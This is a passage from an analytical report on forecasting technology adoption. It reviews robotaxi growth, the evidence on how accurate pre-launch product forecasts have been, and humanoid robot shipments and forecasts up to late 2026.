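| September 2025 | about 1,020,000 | 3.3 |
| September 2026 | 1,529,000 | 1.5 |

Waymo's national fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 4,000 in October 2026, roughly doubling each year. The cars are concentrated in its oldest markets. Bloomberg estimated that in September Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver (Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). By late October it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*), up from three at the end of 2024.

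Chinese companies have grown at a similar pace. Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, as many as Waymo was giving that spring, and Pony.ai ended the year with more than 1,000 cars. Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 with a few cars, each with an employee in the passenger seat. It gave its first rides there without an employee in January 2026, almost seven years after Musk's forecast.

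Several well-funded competitors did not last that long. Argo AI closed in October 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped supporting it. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

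The robotaxi companies that have survived are still expensive to run. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division also contains other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's.

### Why it took so long to remove the driver

A car that handles ordinary traffic well must also handle rare situations, such as a police officer waving it through a red light or a mattress in the road. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles, on average. It will then meet one of them every 10,000 miles. If engineers have dealt with 900 of the kinds, the car will still meet one it can't handle every 100,000 miles, and engineers will wait an average of ten million miles to see any particular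 one of the remaining 100.

One failure in 100,000 miles is easy to overlook in a car with a driver, since someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to intervene only about once in eight years. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so the same rate would have caused more than three failures a day with nobody at the wheel. A demonstration drive can therefore look almost perfect when the car is years from being ready. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls gradually turning driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo competes with Tesla, which is taking that route, but the arithmetic supports its warning.

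Proving that a car is safe also takes a lot of driving. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. If driverless cars were equally dangerous, they would have about a 5% chance of covering 240 million miles without a death (e^(−240/80)). A hundred test cars each driving 30,000 miles a year would need 80 years to cover that distance, while Waymo's Californian fleet could do it in less than two years. Companies can show progress sooner by counting minor collisions, which are much more common. Waymo reported 201 in California that quarter, down from 291, while driving 18% more miles.

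Companies then have to repeat some of the work in each city. Before opening in Germany, Waymo planned to map the streets and test its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). It also needs permission to operate, and somewhere to charge, clean and repair the cars. Rules can differ even within the European Union, which agreed on technical approval for fully automated vehicles in 2022 but leaves traffic law to each country. Duboz and colleagues found that only Germany and France allowed companies to offer driverless transport services.

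Waymo's cars still need help from remote staff. In the third quarter, these staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard points out that this work rises with miles driven, whether or not anyone is in the car. The cars drove almost 48% of their miles without a rider, so much of the help probably went to empty cars.

Unlike a fault in one human driver, a problem with a robotaxi can also affect the whole fleet at once. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its weekly rides in California during July and August were about 9% below June's.

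### Fast growth once the service worked

While every robotaxi needs a paid safety driver, expanding the fleet mostly increases losses. Removing the driver makes it worthwhile to add cars, and each new car also provides evidence about rare situations. Waymo could then use largely the same software in each new city. In October 2026, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

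Demand for robotaxis already existed. People were used to ordering cars through an app and could try a robotaxi for one fare. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up before Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. A model based on households copying their neighbours' purchases would explain little of this growth, because Waymo decides how many cars to add and where. The 26-fold rise in Californian rides also began in the month the state let Waymo charge for them across San Francisco, so part of it reflects a regulator's decision.

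Growth has since become less even. Rides in California fell by 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while miles driven rose by 18%. September was a record month, but only about 8% above the previous weekly peak in April. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been used to prepare for new areas, or that the freeway pause left them badly distributed. Measuring adoption by fleet size or mileage would have missed the fall in rides.

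Growing from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months would require a growth factor of four per year, twice the recent rate. Uber, which now relies on other companies' technology, has set a goal of 100,000 robotaxis. This time it plans to start in 2027 but has given no date for reaching the total, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025).

### Bass scenarios for Europe

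Duboz and colleagues used the Bass model to project how many new passenger cars in the European Union and the United Kingdom would drive themselves by 2050. They had no sales history to fit, so they set p at 0.002, based on studies of new car technologies in Europe. They chose q to match milestones from the literature and revised their scenarios after interviewing seven experts in 2023.

The table covers Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within set limits, such as a mapped area. The shares come from running the published equation with its published parameters and assuming 15 million new cars a year.

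| Scenario | q | First year with at least 1% of new cars | Share in 2040 | Share in 2045 | Share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.26 | 2040 | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Baseline | 0.335 | 2035 | 6% | 23% | 56% |
| Fast | 0.4 | 2030 | 45% | | |

The paper gives the fast scenario's q as 0.04, which must be a misprint for something like 0.4. With 0.04, the "fast" share in 2040 would be only 3%, half the baseline share. The fast scenario's Level 4 curve ends in 2043, when cars that can drive anywhere are replacing Level 4 cars.

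With p = 0.002 and q = 0.335, first purchases peak about 15 years after launch. With the commonly used average p of 0.03, they would peak in less than seven. A low p seems sensible for an expensive technology that people must trust with their lives, but the starting year matters just as much. If the baseline curve began in 2030 instead of 2035, its share in 2040 would be 23% instead of 6%. The Bass model doesn't predict the starting year, and forecasters in the 2010s got that year wrong.

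### Where robots resemble cars, and where they don't

General-purpose robots that work near children or shoppers have the same problem with rare situations as self-driving cars. A robot may fold laundry well for months before it encounters a toddler under the table. A heavy robot could injure someone by falling, and an employer or insurer would want evidence that this hardly ever happens. Robot makers will probably also need remote staff for a long time. Waymo's cars in California need less than one remote stop per car per day, while early household robots may need a person to guide them through whole chores.

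However, a robot does not have to match a human's speed to be useful. A car that drove at 10 miles an hour would be a nuisance on most roads, but a robot that took three hours to tidy a kitchen overnight could still be worth having. It can usually stop and wait for help, whereas a car that stops on a freeway creates a new danger. (A two-legged robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't safely switch itself off either.)

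Most of a robot's mistakes would also do less harm than a car's. If a household robot did 50 small jobs a day and spoiled one in a hundred, at an average cost of $5, the damage would come to about $900 a year. Some families would put up with that, but no regulator would accept a car that crashed on one trip in a hundred. Makers could also sell robots that don't do dangerous jobs, such as bathing a baby or frying food. Driver assistance sold in the millions while driverless cars were still rare, so robots that need some supervision could sell in large numbers before fully independent ones exist.

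General-purpose robots have a harder problem than self-driving cars because their work is more varied. Driving is one task, on roads built to common standards, and Waymo can map a city once for thousands of cars. Every home has its own layout, cupboards and breakable objects, which a household robot has to learn to serve one customer. A chain of similar warehouses would be closer to Waymo's situation, because the robots could share what they learn about the shelves, and the operator could keep repair staff on site.

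## How accurate forecasts made before launch have been

The forecasts for robotaxis, smart glasses and the Segway became well known partly because they were so wrong, so they are a poor guide to how accurate forecasts usually are. A fairer test applies the same methods to many products and compares every forecast with later sales. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) ran such a test on American consumer electronics in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*. Their better methods missed by about half of a product's average annual sales, even with information that no real forecaster would have had.

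### Forecasting 21 products from 23 earlier ones

Goodwin and colleagues used a trade association's sales records to make forecasts as if it were 1995. Their analogues were 23 products launched before then, including black-and-white television, the fax machine and the camcorder. They used these to forecast 21 later products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones.

They fitted a Bass curve to each analogue's sales up to 1995 and applied its p and q to the later products. They then compared the forecasts with 210 annual sales figures, about ten per product. They measured each error against the product's average annual sales, so that a small miss in a first year with few sales would not dominate the results. For a product that sold a million units in an average year, an error of 50% means the forecast was off by half a million units in a typical year.

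Goodwin and colleagues took m from a curve fitted to each product's actual sales. A forecaster working before launch would also have had to estimate m, which is the hardest part of the problem.

| Where p and q came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| The product's own sales, with hindsight | 13.7% |
| The best of the 23 analogues, with hindsight | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 analogues | 53.3% |
| Average of the five most similar analogues | 53.4% |
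| Regression on the products' characteristics | 53.8% |
| Weighted average of the three most similar analogues | 59.4% |
| The single most similar analogue | 64.9% |
| Published averages, corrected for records that start late | 69.0% |
| One analogue picked at random | 69.3% |
| Published averages, uncorrected | 103.1% |

The first row shows how far real sales depart from any Bass curve. The second shows that a forecaster who always chose the best analogue would still have missed by 30%, because no earlier product had quite the same history.

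Nobody found a way to recognise the ideal analogue in advance. Goodwin and colleagues compared products on 13 characteristics, such as portability, whether a small business could use them and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy one. Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly more accurate than those based on one picked at random. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) describes an earlier attempt to derive p and q from attributes such as saving time or carrying a technical risk. The equations explained 85% of the variation among 20 products, but their predictions were unsatisfactory in cross-validation.

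Averaging several analogues helped more than searching for the right one. In 1,000 random draws, the average error fell quickly as the number of analogues rose to five or six, and hardly at all after that. For DVD players, the single most similar product gave an error of 113%, while the average of the five most similar gave 16%. But the forecast for personal video recorders was off by more than 200% even with five analogues.

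Published averages did badly partly because they came from older products and partly because products within any group vary a lot. Goodwin and colleagues checked 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics, and found no significant difference in p or q between the groups after allowing for launch date, market size and length of record. Golder and Tellis found that time-saving products grew more slowly, so 54 products may be too few to reveal a real difference. Still, deciding whether a household robot is an appliance or an electronic device would probably not narrow the estimates of its p and q by much.

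If m is also wrong, the errors get larger. A forecaster who had p and q exactly right but set m at twice its true value would overestimate each year's sales by 100%.

The Bass model can forecast poorly even with a long sales record. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted five models to 33 quarters of home solar installations in Austin, Texas, and predicted the next five quarters. The Bass model did worst and was off by an average of 106 households a quarter. A model that accounted for each household's costs and nearby installations was off by an average of 32, but it needed years of household records, which do not exist before a launch.

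### Faster imitation after 1995

Many of the electronics forecasts underestimated the speed of adoption because q was higher for the later products. The later products also had shorter sales records, which inflate estimates of q, so some of the difference could have come from the data. Goodwin and colleagues therefore fitted an equation that separates the effect of launch date from that of record length. It puts q 0.485 higher for products launched after 1995, an increase larger than the usual average q of 0.38.

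The 0.485 figure overstates the practical difference between the older and newer products. The equation also lets the effect of record length differ between the two groups, so 0.485 is the gap only for a product with no sales data. With ten years of data, the average for the newer products, the same equation gives a q of about 0.36 for the older products and 0.65 for the newer ones. That gap of 0.28 is close to the forecast error, since the regression forecasts of q were too low by 0.26. With p at 0.03, raising q from 0.36 to 0.65 would bring peak sales forward from 6.4 to 4.5 years after launch.

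Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, and they cite other researchers who point to rapidly falling prices. Since Sood and Van den Bulte found little acceleration across a wider range of durables, the rise may be limited to electronics. A forecaster who used a q of 0.65 for robots would be assuming that robot prices will fall as fast as DVD player prices did.

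### What companies report

Companies have reported errors of a similar size. In a survey by Kahn, described in PDMA's *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks*, from a handbook on product development, firms said their forecasts were 58% accurate on average one year after launch. Accuracy was 72% for cheaper versions of existing products, 65% for improved ones, 47% for products in a category new to the company and 40% for products new to the world. Goodwin and colleagues interpret 40% accuracy as an error of about 60%. They also cite a 1967 study of 16 firms in which forecasts for new consumer products had an average error of 49%.

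Kahn's figures are rough because they come from the firms' own recollections and from small samples (29 answers for cheaper versions). They also cover only the first year or so, while most robot forecasts look ten years ahead or more.

Firms have trouble forecasting sales even when they already have customers. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) gave over 6,000 American firms incentives to forecast their sales accurately. The forecasts were still poor, with predictable errors and too much confidence in precise numbers, especially at smaller firms.

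### Asking people whether they will buy

Before launch, a company can ask potential customers whether they intend to buy. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) reviews the evidence on such surveys and gives several reasons why the answers mislead. People know little about a product they have never seen. Many buy only after hearing about other people's experience, and before launch nobody has any. They overstate their interest in products they feel they ought to want, such as exercise machines, and understate their interest in products they are embarrassed to want, such as cars that burn a lot of fuel. Answering the survey can also change whether they later buy, because people tend to act in line with their own predictions.

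Researchers correct for this by weighting each answer by how often people who gave it about earlier products went on to buy them. The review mentions weights of 0.96 for the most likely buyers and 0.36 for the next group. If 50 of 1,000 households were in the first group and 100 in the second, these weights would predict 84 buyers. But if only a fifth of the first group and a twentieth of the second actually bought, there would be 15. The correction therefore depends on finding earlier products whose customers were as honest and well informed as the new product's, and there is no obvious earlier product to compare with a household robot.

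Better survey questions can make forecasts more accurate. In one study in the review, researchers asked students how likely they were to buy a phone with satellite positioning within one month, six months, a year and so on. After statistical smoothing, the answers predicted purchases well. But the study covered only one product and one group of students, and its forecasts went no further than two years.

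Albers doubts that such techniques work for entirely new categories, because people can't imagine how the product will develop or change their lives. Companies can have the same difficulty. T-Mobile, for example, thought that only business travellers would need mobile phones.

The best-known success among forecasts made before launch is for satellite television. In *DIRECTV* (2001), Bass, Gordon and colleagues describe their 1992 forecast of American subscriptions for the five years after the planned launch in 1994. They combined a survey of people's intentions to subscribe with the adoption history of a similar product. According to Goodwin and colleagues' review, managers had to choose between colour television in the 1960s and cable television in the 1980s for that comparison, and chose cable. Bass and his co-authors later judged their forecast "quite good" against actual subscriptions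 through 1999.

The forecasters themselves judged the forecast a success, but their claim is believable because the problem was fairly easy. Satellite television offered much the same thing as cable, with more channels and a better picture, so people in the survey knew what they were being asked about. It was also affordable, with equipment and installation costing an average of $232 in 1999, according to Chicago Booth's *Consumers and Their Satellite Dishes*. Managers forecasting demand for a household robot would have no single earlier service so similar to compare it with.

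### How random error becomes overestimation

Forecasts can end up too high even when nobody is an optimist. *From Noise to Bias* (Feiler and Tong, 2022) attributes this to how companies choose which products to launch. A manager's estimates for possible products may be too high as often as too low. But the manager will tend to launch the products that look best, and their estimates are more likely to be too high.

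Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* gives the example of a manager considering five products, with estimated demand of 35,000 to 58,000 units. Suppose each would sell 45,000, and the estimates are 35,000, 41,000, 44,000, 47,000 and 58,000. They average 45,000, so the manager has no general bias. But she launches the product with the highest estimate, so she plans for 29% more sales than she will get.

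The more products are compared, the more the highest forecast tends to overestimate sales. If all the products would sell equally well, and the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of true sales, the highest of five forecasts will be too high by 35% on average, and the highest of twenty by 56%.

Feiler and his colleagues found the effect in experiments. In one, people looked at details of six houses, chose the one they thought had sold for the most and then estimated its price. They overestimated the price by more than when the researchers assigned them a house at random. In Feiler and Tong's experiments on new products, people given more complicated information made noisier estimates and overestimated their chosen product by more. Under some conditions, choosing a product at random would have earned more than letting people choose, presumably because people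 planned for more sales than they got.

Choosing the most promising product is still usually sensible, but the manager should then lower the forecast for it. Feiler and Tong found that a second, independent forecast helps a lot, even when it comes from someone with the same information. In the example, a colleague who looked only at the chosen product would estimate 45,000 on average. Averaging that with the manager's 58,000 gives 51,500, which halves the error.

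News coverage can select forecasts in the same way. If ten research firms make unbiased forecasts for one market, with errors of the same size as before, the highest will be 46% too high on average. A reader who sees only that forecast will think the whole industry is overoptimistic. Something similar happened in 2013, when headlines about smart glasses used the higher of IHS's two forecasts.

### People who foresaw a big success

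Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that having correctly predicted a surprise, such as the success of the mobile phone, can be a sign of poor judgement. Huge successes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one. Forecasters who overreact to a few striking signs predict them often, so they are more likely to be right when one happens.

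Suppose 5 of 100 new products become huge successes. A bold forecaster predicts success for 30 products, including 3 of the 5. A careful one predicts it for 2 and gets 1 right. The bold forecaster finds three times as many successes but makes 29 mistakes (27 false alarms and 2 misses), compared with 5 for the careful one (1 false alarm and 4 misses).

Denrell and Fang tested whether forecasters who correctly predict extreme outcomes are less accurate overall, using two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from a regular *Wall Street Journal* survey. The survey data covered about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005, according to *That Guy Who Called the Big One*. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst overall record, with an average error of 41.5% compared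 with 17.4% for the others. Another economist correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

Evidence from inflation forecasts may not apply to new products, and a forecaster could be bold because they understand a technology better than others do. Looking at all of their predictions is the way to tell. Someone who expected smartphones to spread quickly, but also expected the same of 3D television and the Segway, has not shown much skill.

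### Whether published forecasts are too high in general

Many of the best-known forecasts were too high, including those for colour television in 1954, American factory robots in 1990 and robotaxis in 2020. AT&T's mobile phone forecast was far too low, and the UN's 2004 forecast for domestic robots was about right. Counting such cases can't show how accurate forecasts have generally been, because people remember and retell the largest errors.

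In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) analysed 423 predictions from 16 reports, the nearest thing to a systematic sample. All the predictions were for at least ten years ahead, on subjects such as technology, energy, population and the economy. As a group, they were as likely to place an event too early as too late, and forecasts that used trends were more accurate than expert opinion.

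This is some evidence against a general bias, but it may not apply to new products. Most of the reports came from governments, international bodies and research organisations with nothing to sell, and the funder had picked them partly for their rigour. Mullins also measured timing error from the date an event happened, so this measure would leave out predictions that never came true.

Forecasters with something to sell are probably more optimistic than those without. Goodwin and colleagues' 2014 review describes managers who deliberately overestimate sales to win money for their project, and others who convince themselves that their project will succeed. The evidence that managers convince themselves comes mainly from products already on sale, where managers who adjust statistical forecasts tend to push them too high. Companies and investors were also the optimists about self-driving cars.

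Some pessimistic forecasts also go unchecked. In 1980 the US Department of Energy used the Bass model and a survey of home builders to forecast the adoption of solar batteries. According to the University of Notre Dame, the department concluded that the technology was not yet good enough for satisfied owners to recommend it, and postponed a large-scale introduction. Nobody could find out how many batteries would have sold. Optimistic forecasts more often lead to a launch, and sales then show whether they were right.

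The forecasts that companies and their backers publish before a product launch are therefore probably too high more often than too low. The total of all such forecasts could still be too low. Suppose forecasters expect nine products to sell 10 million units each and a tenth to sell 1 million. The nine sell 1 million each, but the tenth, like the mobile phone, far exceeds its forecast and sells 100 million. Nine of the ten forecasts are ten times too high, yet the products together sell 109 million units, more than the 91 million forecast.

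## Humanoid robots since 2022

Tesla showed the first prototype of its Optimus humanoid robot in September 2022, when companies sold hardly any humanoids. In the first nine months of 2026, makers shipped over 38,000, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Tesla's forecasts for Optimus were far too high, while several analysts' forecasts for the whole industry were too low. Most of the robots entertain visitors, guide customers or help researchers, so shipments are still a poor measure of how much work humanoids do.

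### Counting humanoids

Research firms' estimates for 2025 range from 13,000 to 18,000 humanoid robots. Omdia estimated 13,000, as reported in China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Counterpoint Research estimated 16,000 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026), and IDC estimated 18,000 in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

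The range is much wider for the first half of 2026. Three of the counts come from the research firms Counterpoint Research (2026), IDC (reported in Gasgoo's *IDC*, 2026) and Smart Analytics Global (reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026). Chinese industry bodies published the two highest counts. One is from an alliance that promotes uses for humanoids (quoted in ChinaTechNews, 2026), and the other is from an industry committee (reported in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

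| Counted by | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 13,000 | |
| Smart Analytics Global | | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese alliance (Chinese makers only) | | over 30,000 |
| Chinese industry committee (China only) | | over 40,000 |

Counts of humanoid robots vary partly because definitions of a humanoid differ. AgiBot, the Shanghai company that leads every research firm's ranking, sells full-size robots, half-size robots and robots on wheels. IDC estimates that it shipped about 5,200 robots in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size, according to CGTN (2026). The International Federation of Robotics' figure of about 7,000 for that year covers only full-size models. Humanoid and four-legged robots together totaled nearly 53,000 in 2025, according to Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments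 to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030*.

The firms disagree most about small makers. For the first half of 2026, IDC counts just over 8,600 robots from AgiBot and about 5,000 from its main competitor, Unitree. Counterpoint counts 9,700 and over 7,000, yet its total is lower than IDC's. All other makers therefore account for about 11,000 robots in IDC's count but only about 5,000 in Counterpoint's. Small companies are harder to track, and some sell machines that one analyst would call humanoids and another would call toys. Noetix's Bumi, for example, costs less than $1,600, and Counterpoint describes it as a robot for interaction rather than work.

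Estimates also differ because some include robots that manufacturers keep for their own use. Omdia put Tesla's share of the 2025 market at 1%, or about 130 robots, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Counterpoint put it at nearly 5%, or up to 800 robots. Counterpoint counted robots installed that year, so its figure probably includes those Tesla used in its own factories.

The figures for AgiBot, at least, are consistent. Counterpoint's market shares imply that the company shipped about 19,400 robots between the start of 2025 and September 2026. AgiBot put its cumulative production at 20,000 as of September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint may have relied on AgiBot's own numbers, so the match is reassuring but not independent confirmation.

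Growth has been very fast whichever count is right, though slower than the headlines suggest. IDC reported that shipments rose 432% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That implies about 4,700 robots in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 13,300 for the second half. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were therefore 88% higher than in the previous six months, a doubling every six or seven months.

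Average prices are easy to misread too. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that the average price of a humanoid fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. But IDC's revenue figure for all of 2025, about $440 million, works out at $24,000 a robot. If the figures are comparable, the average dropped to about $20,000 in late 2025 and then rose by almost half. This is probably because small, cheap robots made up a larger share of sales in late 2025 than before or after, not because makers raised their prices that much.

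### Who buys them

Counterpoint found that entertainment, performance, data production and research still accounted for over 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026. Another 19% were used to greet and guide the public, 13% went to manufacturing, and 5% went to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while the world's factories install over 600,000 industrial robots a year.

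In data production, people guide robots through tasks to record examples for training software. The robot industry is therefore one of the largest buyers of its own robots. These purchases could grow for several years even if no factory finds humanoids worth their price, and could fall sharply if developers find a cheaper way to collect data.

IDC's figures show a similar mix, though it is changing gradually. Koetsier reports that laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres took about 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

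Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict both firms. It classes over 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial", while Counterpoint's categories for factories, warehouses and public guidance total only 37%. Both figures could be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies hire for shows, but then the 70% figure is not evidence that humanoids have moved into ordinary work. TechRepublic nevertheless introduced the figure by writing that the robots are "starting to clock in for work".

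The latest growth has come mainly from robots that interact with the public. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded 16,000, about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half. More than half of the increase came from UBTECH, whose share rose from 4.4% to 19.8% after it introduced lifelike robots of this kind. Chimelong, a Chinese theme-park operator, could have nearly 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year. The new robots move far better than SoftBank's Pepper did, but a park that buys them as an attraction may still lose interest once visitors get used to them, as many of Pepper's customers did.

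Most customers at least take delivery of the humanoid robots they order. IDC estimated that cumulative orders had passed 35,000 by the end of 2025 and that makers shipped nearly 18,000 robots that year (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*). That left at most about 17,000 orders outstanding, and makers shipped nearly 25,000 robots in the next six months. These orders are much better evidence of demand than refundable deposits for a household robot such as 1X's Neo.

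Chinese customers took 78% of the robots in IDC's count, and Chinese companies made 95%. Government policy accounts for some of this. Beijing has told local governments to subsidise robot startups with land and offices and has ordered banks to lend to them on good terms, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. The United States has generally stopped authorising new foreign-made models of advanced robots for import or sale, although models already approved can stay on the market. American adoption could therefore lag behind China's even if American firms want humanoids just as much.

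### What they can do in late 2026

Humanoids have become very good at moving around. More than 100 teams entered the Beijing humanoid half-marathon in April 2026, and 38% of them used fully autonomous navigation. IDC reports that some robots ran faster than people. The race tested balance and navigation, but not the ability to handle objects.

Robots have also begun several kinds of indoor work. At an electronics factory in Nanchang, AgiBot's wheeled G2 runs quality tests on new tablets at the speed of the production line. AgiBot's half-size X2 guides shoppers for more than ten hours a day in ASDA stores, where the company has placed 100 robots. Galbot, another Chinese maker, has moved its pharmacy robots from trials to regular operation.

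At a trade show in August 2026, one humanoid checked high-voltage cabinets for faults, and another closed a gas valve and aimed a fire extinguisher without remote control. Tao and Zhang, who reported on the show, also quote the committee's view that the sector has moved past small trials. But in December, Counterpoint's associate director, Ethan Qi, described deployments in factories, warehouses and logistics as still mostly experimental. The federation's warning that most humanoids do specialised work, often with a remote operator, fits Qi's description better than the committee's.

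Hands remain the hardest part of a humanoid robot. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that on Tesla's results call in October 2026, executives said most of the Optimus design was settling down, but the hand still had problems with custom gears, structure and long-term reliability. Elon Musk added that the robot's AI, mechanical reliability and working life all needed improvement. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) notes that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same obstacles. Tesla has an incentive to play down such problems, so its admission is good evidence that they are real.

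A humanoid that tests tablets or greets shoppers has a general-purpose design and could do other jobs with the same body, but so far each customer tends to use it for one or two.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Enough time has passed to check a few forecasts. The 2026 outcomes below assume that makers ship as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third, which would bring Counterpoint's total for the year to about 54,000.

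| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Elon Musk | About 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 | Between about 130 and 800 |
| March 2025 | Elon Musk | About 50,000 Optimus robots in 2026 | Far fewer |
| By January 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 14,000 humanoids in China in 2026 | Passed by June |
| January 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 28,000 | Passed by September |
| March 2026 | Bank of America | 90,000 worldwide in 2026 | About two thirds too high |
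| June 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 50,000 in China in 2026 | About right, or a little high |
| August 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Nearly 60,000 worldwide in 2026 | Probably somewhat high |

Musk gave both Optimus figures at a company meeting. The 50,000 figure is more than all the world's makers had shipped by October 2026, by Counterpoint's count. Tesla did not publish its Optimus output in its results that month. Production had just begun on a line in Fremont, California, designed for a million robots a year. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reported that Musk said it would take at least another year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week, and that he expected deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. Many of the robots built before then will practise tasks in Tesla's "Optimus Academy", because the company doesn't already have a large fleet of robots collecting data the way its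 cars do.

In early December, Musk again predicted a useful Optimus at scale in the fourth quarter of 2027, but he did not say how many robots that meant (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). Without a number, the forecast is harder to prove wrong and less useful for estimating adoption.

Morgan Stanley, by contrast, initially forecast too few humanoids for China in 2026. It started with 14,000, doubled that in January, and raised it to 50,000 in June because more Chinese companies, including the carmaker XPeng, had announced mass production (Chen, 2026, *China's robot rush*). The latest forecast would be almost exactly right if it covers everything Chinese companies sell. If it covers only robots sold in China, the total will be nearer 42,000.

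Other analysts' forecasts have also been too low. In April the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce expected China's output to grow by up to 94% in 2026 (*China's Humanoid Robot Output to Surge 94% in 2026*). By July it had raised its forecast to 107% (*Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report*, 2026). In Counterpoint's worldwide count, where nearly all the makers are Chinese, shipments in the first nine months of 2026 were already 138% above the total for 2025.

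Humanoid shipments have run ahead of schedule, but forecasts of what the robots would do have been less accurate than forecasts of how many there would be. In January 2026 Counterpoint predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics took 18% in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple to meet that forecast. By August, Counterpoint was predicting only that industrial and service uses would overtake entertainment and research within five years.

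### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

Long-range forecasts come from investment banks and market research firms. The banks (Goldman Sachs, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America) sell research and share trading to investors and earn fees when companies raise money. The market research firms (IDC, Omdia, Smart Analytics Global and Berg Insight) sell reports, mostly to technology companies. *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (AZoRobotics, 2026) reports Berg Insight's forecast, and *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Bank of America's.

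| Forecaster | Published | Forecast | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | February 2024 | 1.4 million shipped in 2035 | Better AI, cheaper parts |
| Citi | December 2024 | 648 million in use by 2050 | Robots cheaper than wages |
| Morgan Stanley | Spring 2025 | Over 1 billion in use by 2050 | Share of jobs robots could do |
| Omdia | January 2026 | 2.6 million shipped in 2035 | Better AI |
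| Bank of America | March 2026 | 1.2 million shipped in 2030; 3 billion in use by 2060 | Labour shortages, cheaper parts |
| IDC | April 2026 | Over 510,000 shipped in 2030 | Better hardware, more uses, rental |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | 446,000 shipped in China in 2030 | Makers' plans, government policy |
| Smart Analytics Global | August 2026 | 500,000 shipped in 2030 | Purchases by companies |
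| Berg Insight | September 2026 | 26 million shipped in 2040 | New factories, investment |
| IDC | September 2026 | Over 750,000 shipped in 2030 | As in April |

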